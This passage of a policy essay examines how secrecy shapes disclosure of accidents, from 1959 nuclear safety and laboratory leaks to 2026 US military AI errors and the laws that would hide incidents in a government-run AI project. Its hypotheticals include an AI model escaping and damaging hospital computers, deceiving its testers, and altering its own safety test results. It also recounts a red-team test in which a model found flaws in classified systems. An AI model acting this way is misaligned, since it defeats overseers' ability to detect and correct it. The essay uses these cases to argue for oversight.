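The officials who stalled had the safety reports, and cost, military readiness and pride explain much of their delay. But for years secrecy also kept almost everyone outside the system from pressing them, and they gave way once outsiders could press them. A 1959 Sandia study suggests that insiders understood the effect outside pressure could have. It warned that an accidental nuclear explosion could provoke "public and diplomatic reactions leading to disastrous curtailment of military readiness."

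Secrecy also kept lessons from people inside the system. The accident data for the same 1959 study came from armed services that were reluctant to share it, and the study recommended a channel for reporting every accident to the Atomic Energy Commission. Four decades later William Stevens, a retired Sandia safety official, wrote a history of the laboratory's safety work and tried to keep the classification low so that as many weapons specialists as possible could read it. Sandia distributed it at a higher classification, and when Stevens prepared a shorter version, the Department of Energy raised the classification of that too. The Strategic Air Command's official history, written in 1988, said that its alert flights had no incidents until 1966, five years after the Goldsboro accident.

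## Birmingham, Dugway and Lanzhou: laboratory accidents that were disclosed

Governments sometimes disclose accidents promptly. British officials did in 1978, when smallpox infected a woman who worked above a laboratory in Birmingham. Chinese officials promptly disclosed that SARS had escaped from an institute in Beijing in 2004, as the Pentagon did in 2015 after the US Army shipped live anthrax by mistake. A 2019 leak of brucella bacteria from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, is harder to classify, because officials soon admitted the leak but took much longer to report how many people it had infected. These cases count against the argument from precedent, which relies on past cases of states hiding accidents. But in all four, somebody outside the responsible laboratory found the problem first.

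### Smallpox in Birmingham, 1978

Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, fell ill on 11 August 1978, ten months after the world's last known natural case of smallpox. Her doctors first thought her spots were chickenpox or a drug reaction. On 24 August she went into hospital, where staff suspected smallpox. That evening Henry Bedson, who ran a smallpox laboratory on the floor below Parker's department, examined fluid from her blisters under an electron microscope and saw the brick-shaped particles of a pox virus.

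The authorities ordered Bedson's laboratory to close the next day. BBC News' *How smallpox claimed its final victim* reports that health workers had vaccinated more than 500 people by 28 August. British and foreign reporters soon arrived in the city. On 30 August the government asked R. A. Shooter, a professor of microbiology, to investigate. Bedson killed himself in early September, and Parker died on 11 September. Her mother caught a mild case and recovered.

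Officials could hardly have hidden the Birmingham accident, since a smallpox case in someone who had not been abroad strongly suggested a laboratory source. They also had little reason to try. Bedson's was a university laboratory working in association with WHO, as a minister told Parliament that November (Hansard 1978), and it had no military secrets to protect.

Shooter's team finished in December 1978, but the government did not publish the team's findings until July 1980. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, was prosecuting the university, and government lawyers advised against publishing before the trial. Ministers still sent copies on 21 December to WHO, the university and the trade unions concerned, so that they could act on the safety findings. Laboratories that held the most dangerous pathogens also got copies, according to Hansard (1979). Somebody leaked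 the findings to the press within two weeks. The full report on the Windscale fire, by contrast, stayed secret for 30 years.

In Shooter's *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox* (1980), the team had "no doubt" that Parker caught a strain used in Bedson's laboratory, but could not be certain how. It thought the most likely route was a service duct with a badly fitting inspection panel. The duct led from a laboratory room to a small room about eight feet above, where Parker made telephone calls several times a day. A visitor to the laboratory might also have carried the virus to Parker on hands or clothes.

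Some experts who had worked with smallpox doubted that ordinary laboratory work would put enough virus into the air. Mark Pallen, who wrote a book about the outbreak, told the BBC that nobody "in the know" really believed the duct theory. These doubts concern the route the virus took and do little to weaken the finding that it came from the laboratory. In October 1979 the magistrates dismissed the case against the university without publishing their reasons. The university maintained that the verdict cleared it, although in June 1980 an MP referred to its "admission of liability" (Hansard, 1980).

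The team also found a missed warning from 1966, when a mild form of smallpox infected 73 people in the region. The first known patient was a photographer who used the same studio and darkroom as Parker. Bedson's notes show that the laboratory had begun growing a mild strain 11 days before the photographer fell ill, and smallpox usually takes 10 to 12 days to appear. At the time, people assumed he had caught it from immigrants he met at parties and pubs. The head of the department was worried enough to invite two outside experts to inspect the laboratory, and they were satisfied with its precautions. Nobody held a formal inquiry into the source. Shooter's team thought the laboratory was probably responsible but could not be sure after 12 years.

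So Britain disclosed the 1978 accident quickly, but an inquiry in 1966 might have prevented it. Openness does little good if nobody investigates.

### SARS escapes in Beijing, 2004

China hid SARS for months in 2003, but when the disease came back the following spring, its health ministry told WHO within a day of the first positive test.

The first patient to spread SARS in the 2004 outbreak was a postgraduate student named Song, who had worked at China CDC's National Institute of Virology in Beijing. Song fell ill on 25 March 2004, and a hospital treated her for pneumonia. One of her nurses fell ill on 5 April, four days after China stopped daily reporting of SARS cases. Doctors thought the nurse might have tuberculosis. On 21 April another hospital found SARS antibodies in the nurse's blood and notified the local disease-control office.

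The ministry informed WHO on 22 April. The next day the state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Song and another patient had worked in the same laboratory and that the infection might have come from there, according to *New SARS cases in China may stem from lab* (2004) by CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research center at the University of Minnesota. The ministry had already closed the laboratory. A joint team of WHO and Chinese investigators entered the institute on 30 April (WHO, *Disease Outbreak News*, 2004).

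According to Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, investigators found that staff had treated the live virus with chemicals to kill it, then used it in an ordinary laboratory. Nobody had checked that the treatment worked, and it probably hadn't. The investigators also tested the blood of two colleagues who had been ill in early February, and found that they had probably had SARS too. Testing them at the time would have given the institute a warning about seven weeks before Song fell ill. It is unclear whether their managers suspected anything.

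Many of Liang's team worked for Beijing's health authorities and had a reason to praise the response, but WHO also judged that it was swift and effective once the alarm was raised. The outbreak ended in May after infecting nine people, not counting the two February cases, and killing Song's mother.

On 1 July the ministry released its findings, which blamed negligence, and the government punished five senior officials of China CDC (China Daily, 2004). Radio Free Asia's *TOP CHINESE DISEASE EXPERT QUITS OVER SARS OUTBREAK* (2004) reported that Li Liming, the agency's director, resigned for "mismanagement" of the virus. The punished officials ranked below the ministers who had decided to disclose the outbreak. The punishments may have shown managers that the government took safety seriously, but they also gave the next director a reason to hide an infection.

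### Live anthrax from Dugway, 2015

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, produced anthrax spores for research and for testing equipment. Technicians treated the spores with gamma radiation to kill them, tested a sample to see whether anything would still grow, and shipped the rest as harmless. From 2004 to 2015, many shipments contained live spores.

On 22 May 2015 a private company told the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) that it had found a low concentration of live spores in one of these shipments. The CDC traced the spores to Dugway and notified the Pentagon, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). Within a week a Pentagon spokesman had publicly named Dugway. Officials then believed that suspect samples had gone to laboratories in as many as nine states and one foreign country, according to *Anthrax shipments came from military site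 in Utah desert* (Mccombs and Burns, 2015).

By July a Pentagon review had raised the total to 86 laboratories. The deputy defense secretary called the shipments "a massive institutional failure," according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. A House subcommittee held a public hearing that month. GAO, Congress's audit agency, put the final count at 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors.

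How could this go on for over ten years? When the Pentagon retested 33 of Dugway's supposedly dead batches, 17 grew live anthrax, as U.S. Forces Korea reported. But Dugway tested far less than other military laboratories did, and a small sample easily misses a few survivors. Suppose that ten spores in a batch survive and technicians test 5 percent of it. The chance that the sample contains none of the ten is

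0.95^10 ≈ 0.60,

so the batch would pass more often than not. If they tested 20 percent, it would pass only about one time in nine. These numbers are only an illustration, but they suggest how staff could follow their procedures correctly, as the review found they apparently had, and still ship live anthrax. The recipients expected dead spores and had little reason to look for live ones.

The July review blamed no individuals. In January 2016 the Army published a second report that named a brigadier general and 11 other people who faced possible punishment for failures of leadership, management and technique (Burns (2016), in *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*).

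On this evidence, the Army had not noticed the accident and so did not conceal it. An outside company noticed it and told a civilian agency, so at least two organizations the Pentagon didn't control knew about the accident before the Pentagon did. That makes the quick announcement less impressive, although the Pentagon published much more than it had to.

### Brucella from a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, 2019

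Brucellosis causes fever, headaches and joint pain, and people usually catch it from livestock. In 2019 a state-owned company's plant in Lanzhou was growing brucella bacteria to make animal vaccines. From 24 July to 20 August it used expired disinfectant, so its waste gas still contained live bacteria. The wind carried them toward a nearby veterinary research institute.

On 28 November two students at the institute tested positive, over three months after the leak ended. News of the outbreak came out in stages:

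| Date | What officials or state media reported |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2019 | 96 people had tested positive |
| 26 December 2019 | More than 200 cases; officials blamed the plant and its expired disinfectant |
| 15 September 2020 | 3,245 confirmed infections and 1,401 preliminary positives |
| 5 November 2020 | 6,620 infections |
| 30 November 2020 | 10,528 infections |

The first report came from Xinhua, according to Modern Ghana. The state newspaper China Daily covered the December statement in *Hundreds infected by bacteria in emissions* (Wang, 2019). The plant had lost its licenses for the vaccine by January. DW took the figure for early November from a Communist Party newspaper, and the last figure comes from *Brucellosis Outbreak in China, 2019* (Lina, Kunasekaran and Moa, 2021).

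Officials were reasonably open about the leak and its cause. They acknowledged the outbreak nine days after the first positive tests and explained it less than three weeks after that, even though the explanation embarrassed a state company. They were much slower to disclose the scale, releasing a count in September that was about 16 times as high as the one in their December statement nearly nine months earlier.

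A rising count doesn't prove that officials were hiding the true one, since the Dugway total also grew for months. The testing figures suggest that officials had not looked widely enough. By mid-September Lanzhou had tested more than 21,800 people, according to Yicai Global's *China's Lanzhou Reports Over 3,200 Brucellosis Cases Due to Vaccine Lab Fumes*, and about 15 percent had confirmed infections. By the end of November it had tested 68,571, and the share was still about 15 percent. If the first round had found most of the victims, the share should have fallen as testing widened, so thousands of people had probably been infected for a year without knowing it.

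COVID-19 explains some of this, because it overwhelmed Chinese health authorities within weeks of the December statement. But antibiotics can usually treat brucellosis, and residents who believed the outbreak was confined to one institute had no reason to ask for a test. Lanzhou counts as a disclosed leak, but the delay in disclosing how far the infection had spread was harmful for most of the people infected.

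### When do states disclose?

Officials may have disclosed these accidents because the patients could be identified, doctors outside the program saw them, the harm was already visible, the work had little military value, and someone fairly junior could be blamed.

Patients and visible harm are neither necessary nor sufficient for disclosure. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from the Dugway shipments, yet the Pentagon announced them. Sverdlovsk had patients, visible harm and doctors outside the program, but the Soviet government still lied about the accident.

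The difference was probably what an honest account would have revealed. Admitting the Sverdlovsk accident would have exposed an illegal weapons program. Dugway belonged to the Army, but its mistake concerned supposedly harmless samples that it already sent to outside laboratories, so the Pentagon could describe the whole accident without revealing a weapon. The other three laboratories did civilian work. This explanation fits these four cases and Sverdlovsk better than the number of patients does, though four cases that happened to become public can't prove it.

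Having someone to blame probably also made disclosure easier. The people punished weren't always junior, and included the head of a national agency in Beijing and a general at Dugway. It seems to have been enough that the people who decided to disclose ranked above those who were blamed.

Inside a classified program, the military-value condition would almost never be met. The program could easily find a culprit, but could not punish one in public without saying what had gone wrong. Patients, outside doctors and visible harm would appear only if the accident reached people beyond the site. Even then, a doctor could identify the disease without learning what caused the release.

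The same would be true of a secret AI project. If one of its systems escaped and damaged a hospital's computers, there would be victims, and engineers outside the project could examine the damage. If a system deceived its testers and they caught it in time, there would be no victims and no damage for outsiders to examine. The company that found Dugway's mistake could report it because it had the spores in its own laboratory and was free to call the CDC. Outside testers of a secret AI model would need similar access to the model and the same freedom to report to another agency, and the project's leaders would have to agree to both before anything went wrong.

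## AI errors in US military and intelligence work, 2026

The United States has no government-run AGI project, but its military and intelligence agencies already use frontier AI on classified material. Three cases from that work became public in 2026, though the government volunteered little about any of them. Armed Americans nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake, an AI model found weaknesses in classified computer systems during a test, and missiles hit a school in Iran after AI had helped with the targeting.

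### A false report about a Chinese ship

According to an intelligence report that circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. On 18 September, CNN reported that the intelligence was false and that an analyst had used AI to prepare the report. CNN's story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), relied on four anonymous sources.

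The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. According to ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst entered this intelligence into a chatbot, which combined open sources with classified intercepts from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard intelligence report format, and sent the report out.

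The formatting may have done as much harm as the original mistake, because officers who receive a report in the usual form assume that somebody has weighed the evidence. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar layout apparently made a flawed analysis look like a conventional one. The incorrect report moved through the system quickly and unaltered, as the first radiation figures from Chernobyl did.

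The military came close to acting on the false report. Two of CNN's sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of them and a third source said that planes were already in the air, according to the passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials checked the basis of the report and caught the error only just before the operation was due to start. CNN's text credits the discovery to unnamed officials who examined the analyst's work. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* seems to misread this and credits the analyst.

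One source said the report "almost started a war." A boarding might have ended in an apology, but nobody could have been sure of that with armed Americans on a Chinese ship during another war.

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify where the ship was bound. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch did not respond to CNN's questions. Without seeing the analyst's exchange with the chatbot, outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot invented a match, relied on a bad source or misread an ambiguous entry in the manifest, and each of those errors would need a different remedy.

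The episode was exposed about three to six months after it happened, depending on when in the spring that was. Exposure could easily have taken longer, since foreign governments could at most have noticed American planes near the ship.

The story appeared six days before Chinese President Xi Jinping was due in Washington, where AI was on the agenda. Perhaps a source wanted to influence that meeting, or to slow the military's adoption of AI. The sources' motives and the story itself are hard to check, but more than one person described the preparations, which makes the story somewhat more credible. Chinese analysts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times used the episode to argue that the two countries should work together on AI safety (Feng, 2026, *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*).

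### Did Mythos break into classified systems?

American agencies ran the classified-systems test on purpose, so it was neither an accident nor a near miss. It belongs here because it produced a warning about what AI can do, and that warning started inside a secret system.

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, briefly mentioned the test at a Senate banking committee hearing. He said that Anthropic's AI model Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. His source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and the military's Cyber Command.

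Twelve days later, an anonymous US official gave the Associated Press a narrower account, reported in *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the model together, and that within hours it had found some vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems. That did not mean it could exploit them in that time. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that this was a red-team test, in which an organization has its own defenses attacked to find weak points, and that nobody had broken in from outside.

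The two accounts differ on what the model did and how many systems were affected. Warner said the model "broke into" the systems, while the official said only that it had found flaws. Finding a flaw is easier than using it to break in, and an attacker may still face other defenses. Warner also referred to "almost all" classified systems, while the official's "certain vulnerabilities" could mean a handful of flaws in a few systems.

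But the official's denial covered only what the model could do within those first hours, so it left open whether Mythos exploited the flaws later. The official's version is probably safer to rely on, since the official was describing the test and Warner was repeating what a general had told him, though an official might well want to calm people after a remark like Warner's. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

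Warner's sentence also came to sound more certain as it spread. When a Pakistani newspaper printed Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026), the subheading attributed the words directly to the NSA chief. A reader would have thought the agency's head had publicly admitted a break-in, when the public had only a senator's account of what he had said.

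The test was part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding flaws in important software before attackers do. The program began in April, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), so the public probably heard of the test within about two months, which is fast for anything involving classified networks. The government also had a good reason to withhold the details, because naming the systems before they were repaired would have helped attackers.

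Outsiders could at least check the general claim about the model's abilities, since companies in Project Glasswing had access to it. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives wrote to the government that month, after it barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's latest models. They called the Mythos models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and many said they regularly used other models for the same work. If Mythos had existed only inside a government project, nobody outside it could have made that assessment.

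### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). About 120 of the dead were children.

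Nobody could have kept the strike secret, because it happened in Iran, which had every reason to publicize it, but responsibility was easier to obscure. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds 'cascade of preventable failures' behind US strike* (2026), citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, reports that American officials knew within hours that their own military had carried out the strike. Yet President Trump publicly blamed Iran when that investigation was far from finished, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026).

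If both accounts are right, the government knew what had happened and misdescribed it, so the accident was concealed for a time. Both accounts call for some caution because PressTV is Iranian state media and Erfan's newsletter openly campaigns against the administration, though both seem to draw on the same Bloomberg investigation. It is also possible that officers knew within hours but had not yet told the president.

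The Pentagon began its inquiry in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but delayed an intelligence review of the case, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. By 19 June the inquiry was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

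The public knows about the cause through leaks. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* recounts a Los Angeles Times report that investigators had found two central failures: the military had missed a note in which an intelligence analyst identified the site as a school, and some of its computer systems did not exchange data. Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, also cited outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI.

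If the Los Angeles Times is right about the note, someone in the system had the correct information before the missile strike, but it did not reach the people choosing targets. Similarly, what the reactor designers knew about the control rods did not reach the operators at Chernobyl.

### How much was AI to blame?

The AI in question is Maven, a system made by the software company Palantir that helps the military sort intelligence and pick targets. It reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) shows that reporters were asking about AI targeting within a month of the strike. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

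That report doesn't settle how much the AI contributed. If the military's records still listed the site as a military one, a human analyst using them might have made the same recommendation. AI would then matter mainly because it let the military choose targets faster than people could check them. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. But if Maven had access to newer evidence and ranked the site highly anyway, the software was at fault. To know which happened, someone would need to see what data Maven had, what it recommended and how long a person spent reviewing the recommendation. Outsiders don't know these things, though the Pentagon's investigators may.

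Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was to blame, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company has contracts to protect, so its denial is weak evidence without the records. It could still be correct, because stale data and a missed note might explain the strike without a software fault. The headline on Erfan's article, that the Pentagon "blames AI", is overstated, because the article lists AI as one of several causes and the Pentagon has published no findings.

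Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). In March, the Pentagon's technology chief had acknowledged that Anthropic was "deeply embedded" in the department, as Fortune (2026) reported. If Amodei was speaking candidly, a developer can have its model deeply embedded in a military and still not learn whether the model contributed to a disaster, which would leave it unable to warn the public.

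David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he too believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but human approval offers little protection if the person has only minutes to judge a recommendation and cannot see the analyst's note.

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, has already tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Using software to look for outdated records or overlooked notes is sensible, but if the original problem was that people trusted the software too readily, more software could make it worse. Outsiders can't judge whether the change is more likely to help or harm while the findings stay secret. According to the same article, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike.

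### Why these cases surfaced

Each of these cases had something that made it hard to contain. Minab had victims in a hostile country, the Mythos test had reached a senator, and the ship operation involved aircrews, a boarding party and the staff who planned it. A rough calculation shows why the number of people matters. Suppose everyone who knows of an error has a 0.5 percent chance of telling a reporter, independently of the others. If 400 people know, the chance that at least one of them talks is

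1 − 0.995^400 ≈ 0.87.

If only four people know, the chance of a leak is about 2 percent. The numbers are invented, and people in a secret program influence one another, but errors that set planes in motion are surely more likely to leak than errors that a supervisor quietly corrects at a desk.

There may be many errors of the second kind. The strategy Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January aims to give AI models to three million military and civilian personnel, at all classification levels. Officials told CNN that tools and safety standards vary across the government, and Schuler notes that there is no single standard for verifying the tools' output. The Pentagon itself may therefore not know how often a chatbot has misled an analyst.

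Leaks and legislators revealed two AI errors and one test result within weeks or months, far sooner than the Goldsboro memo or the full Windscale report became public. They did not reveal an official account detailed enough for outsiders to check. Outsiders also can't use these cases to estimate what share of such errors becomes public, because they can't count the errors that remain secret.

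## A US government-run AI project: what the law would keep secret

The American AI errors of 2026 happened when government agencies used models built by private companies. If the government ran frontier AI development itself, the research, test results and accident reports would be government information too, and US law gives officials several ways to keep it secret. No such project exists yet, but people with very different politics have proposed one.

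### Proposals for a state project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year researching what such a program would need and interviewing more than 100 specialists. They concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI lab, and that a national project would need new data centers with security built in from the start. They also called for oversight like the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could use the technology unchecked. The public version is partly redacted, so outsiders can't assess the full report.

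On the left, the argument is more about ownership than espionage. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) wants the government to take AI companies from their owners without compensation. The legal tool would be the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defense. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* notes that a literal reading of this law might let the government monopolize the computing power needed for frontier training, but that experts disagree about whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

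In milder versions, the government would own part of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that it own half of each large one, and Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with companies about taking shares, according to R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Euronews' *Public ownership of AI?* (2026) also covered the officials' interest in a stake.

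Adam Thierer, who wrote the R Street article, opposes all of these. He argues that officials would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, which would harm innovation and free speech. He says broad taxes or general regulations could address the same concerns. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept a large national program but object to a secret one. They prefer something like the Apollo moon program, which was public and civilian-led and cost about the same share of the economy. They think nothing would make the public more suspicious of AI than secret, militarized development.

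Ackerman complains that most people cannot see into the AI labs. Nationalization would not fix this by itself. If a security agency took over a lab, outsiders would probably see less, because the agency would add classification to the trade secrecy that companies already practice. A civilian agency with a duty to publish could be more open, but the commission's proposal and the Harris report both start from military competition with China.

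### What the government already does

The White House order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The arrangement covers models whose hacking abilities pass a threshold, and the NSA director decides which ones do. The threshold is part of the order's classified benchmarking process. The government's access is also subject to "nondisclosure requirements."

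This arrangement could easily miss the warnings that matter most here. A model that deceived its developers but was only moderately good at hacking would not meet the threshold. Officials might also never examine a model that a company used only internally, because they get access shortly before a release.

The arrangement is also less voluntary than it sounds. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released the model widely only after officials agreed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the program "voluntary" in name only. The center, a liberal think tank that opposes this administration on much else, concedes that another administration might have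 acted against Mythos too.

Officials finished the detailed testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The large companies have read it, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview, and a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants it published (Stan, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). In October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

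Some safety measures are also being developed in private. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that companies were pitching ideas to the White House that would keep their federal contracts coming, while lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc." In November, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center to report informally to a White House office. The center is supposed to be independent. If its staff found a problem that embarrassed the White House, the people they reported to would have a reason to play it down.

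A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* objected that most lab employees lack security clearances, so they can't learn how the government judges the models they build. A government-run project would solve that problem by giving its staff clearances, but it would also bind them to secrecy for life.

### The secrecy rules

The main rule is the executive order on classification, which covers only information that the government owns, controls or has had someone produce for it. The government therefore can't normally classify a private company's discovery that its own model is deceptive. It could classify the same discovery if a government-run project made it, since the discovery would then be the government's own information and closely matches a subject the order allows to be classified, the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems that relate to national security.

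The order's ban on classifying information to hide error or embarrassment would rarely prevent this, since an official could truthfully argue that the report would show rivals what the model can do. Cleared employees may challenge a classification and appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies. But they can only challenge the classification of a document they have seen, and the panel's members all work for the executive branch.

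**The Atomic Energy Act** goes further, making certain information about nuclear weapons and materials secret from the moment anyone creates it, inside or outside government. This information, known as Restricted Data, is therefore called "born secret." Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes the best-known test of the rule. In 1979 *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had put together from interviews and public sources. The government argued that the danger lay in combining ideas that nobody had published together before, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court settled whether the rule is constitutional.

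A language model also combines public information, and Zhang and Henderson think a model that explained how to build a nuclear bomb might well be communicating Restricted Data. If people could extract such knowledge from an open-weight model, its weights might be born secret. But the act punishes people for disclosures only if they intend to harm the United States or have reason to believe the information will be used to harm it. The act also covers only nuclear matters, so a report that a model had lied to its testers would not be born secret unless the lie concerned something like a bomb design.

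Congress could write a law for AI similar to the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the act a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research, but think the executive branch would need new legislation to do it. They expect the First Amendment to be the main obstacle. To stop private researchers from publishing, the government would probably have to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. That requirement would give little protection to the staff of a government project, because they would sign nondisclosure agreements, which courts have enforced against former intelligence officers.

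FOIA would not force the report's release either. Its first exemption covers records that officials have properly classified under an executive order. Judges may inspect the records, but they usually defer to the agency on the harm that release would cause. An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, much as the Air Force did about the warhead at Damascus. The requester would then not know whether an incident had occurred.

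**Special access programs** restrict secrets further. Under the classification order, a few senior officials can create one when the threat to particular information is "exceptional" and ordinary protection is not enough. Even people with a Top Secret clearance must then be approved for that program by name. The Pentagon normally reports its special access programs to the four congressional defense committees. For the most sensitive programs, the defense secretary can waive the usual written report and tell only the chair and the senior opposition member of each committee, eight legislators in total.

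**The state secrets privilege** applies if somebody sues, for example after an escaped model damages a hospital's computers. It lets the government withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security, and a court may then have to dismiss the case. The Supreme Court established the modern form of the privilege in 1953, after a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians aboard sued and asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Court, without reading the report, let the Air Force withhold it. The daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report in 2000. It described poor maintenance and revealed almost nothing about the equipment. In 2005 a federal appeals court refused to reopen the case, because even ordinary details about the plane might have seemed worth protecting at the time. The report would have helped the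 widows prove negligence, and they had to settle for less money than the trial court had awarded.

### Exemptions in AI law

Laws written specifically for AI mostly leave national security alone:

| Rule | Operative words | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | A purely military system falls outside the act; one that also has civilian uses does not |
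| California's SB 53 | Developers may redact published documents to protect "the national security of the United States"; the law yields where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" with a federal body | A federal contract can override the duty to report |
| The White House budget office's 2025 rules on agencies' use of AI | Do not cover AI used "as a component of a National Security System" | Safeguards for civilian agencies do not reach classified military and intelligence systems |

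California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. A federal agency with such a model would not have to report it to the state, because states generally can't regulate the federal government. The public would not see a company's report directly either, because the law keeps individual reports confidential and provides for anonymized summaries.

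### Following one incident to the exits

Suppose an engineer in a government-run project discovers that a new model has been altering its own safety test results. Nobody has been hurt. The engineer's managers think they have fixed the problem and want to continue training, but the engineer disagrees. The law leaves a few ways for the warning to reach people beyond those managers, though the engineer can't use all of them directly.

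**An inspector general** investigates an agency from within. In the intelligence agencies, an employee or contractor with an "urgent concern" can take it to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. This can take up to three weeks, during which the model might already be doing research inside the project.

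The complaint could also stop here. The legal definition of an urgent concern excludes "differences of opinions concerning public policy matters," and managers could describe a disagreement about acceptable risk that way. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine for several weeks, although the inspector general had judged it urgent and credible. Congress found out because the inspector general told the committees it existed. If the project belonged to the Pentagon, the defense secretary could block an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, though Congress would have to be told. Presidents can also replace inspectors general, and Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. The inspector general's office may also not employ anyone who can tell from a model's logs whether the engineer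 is right.

**The intelligence committees** have more power. The law requires agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed," and they can summon witnesses and help cut off a program's funding. They are probably the engineer's best chance of getting the training stopped. But their members depend on the agencies for most of what they know. And if the project were a special access program outside the intelligence agencies, it might report to other committees or only to a handful of members.

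Committee members are also poorly placed to warn the public. The Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress, and Senator Warner's remark about the Mythos test shows that they sometimes disclose a little, but more often they only hint. In 2011 two members of the Senate intelligence committee warned that the government was interpreting a surveillance law in a way that would shock Americans, but they did not feel free to explain how. The public learned what they meant two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked classified documents.

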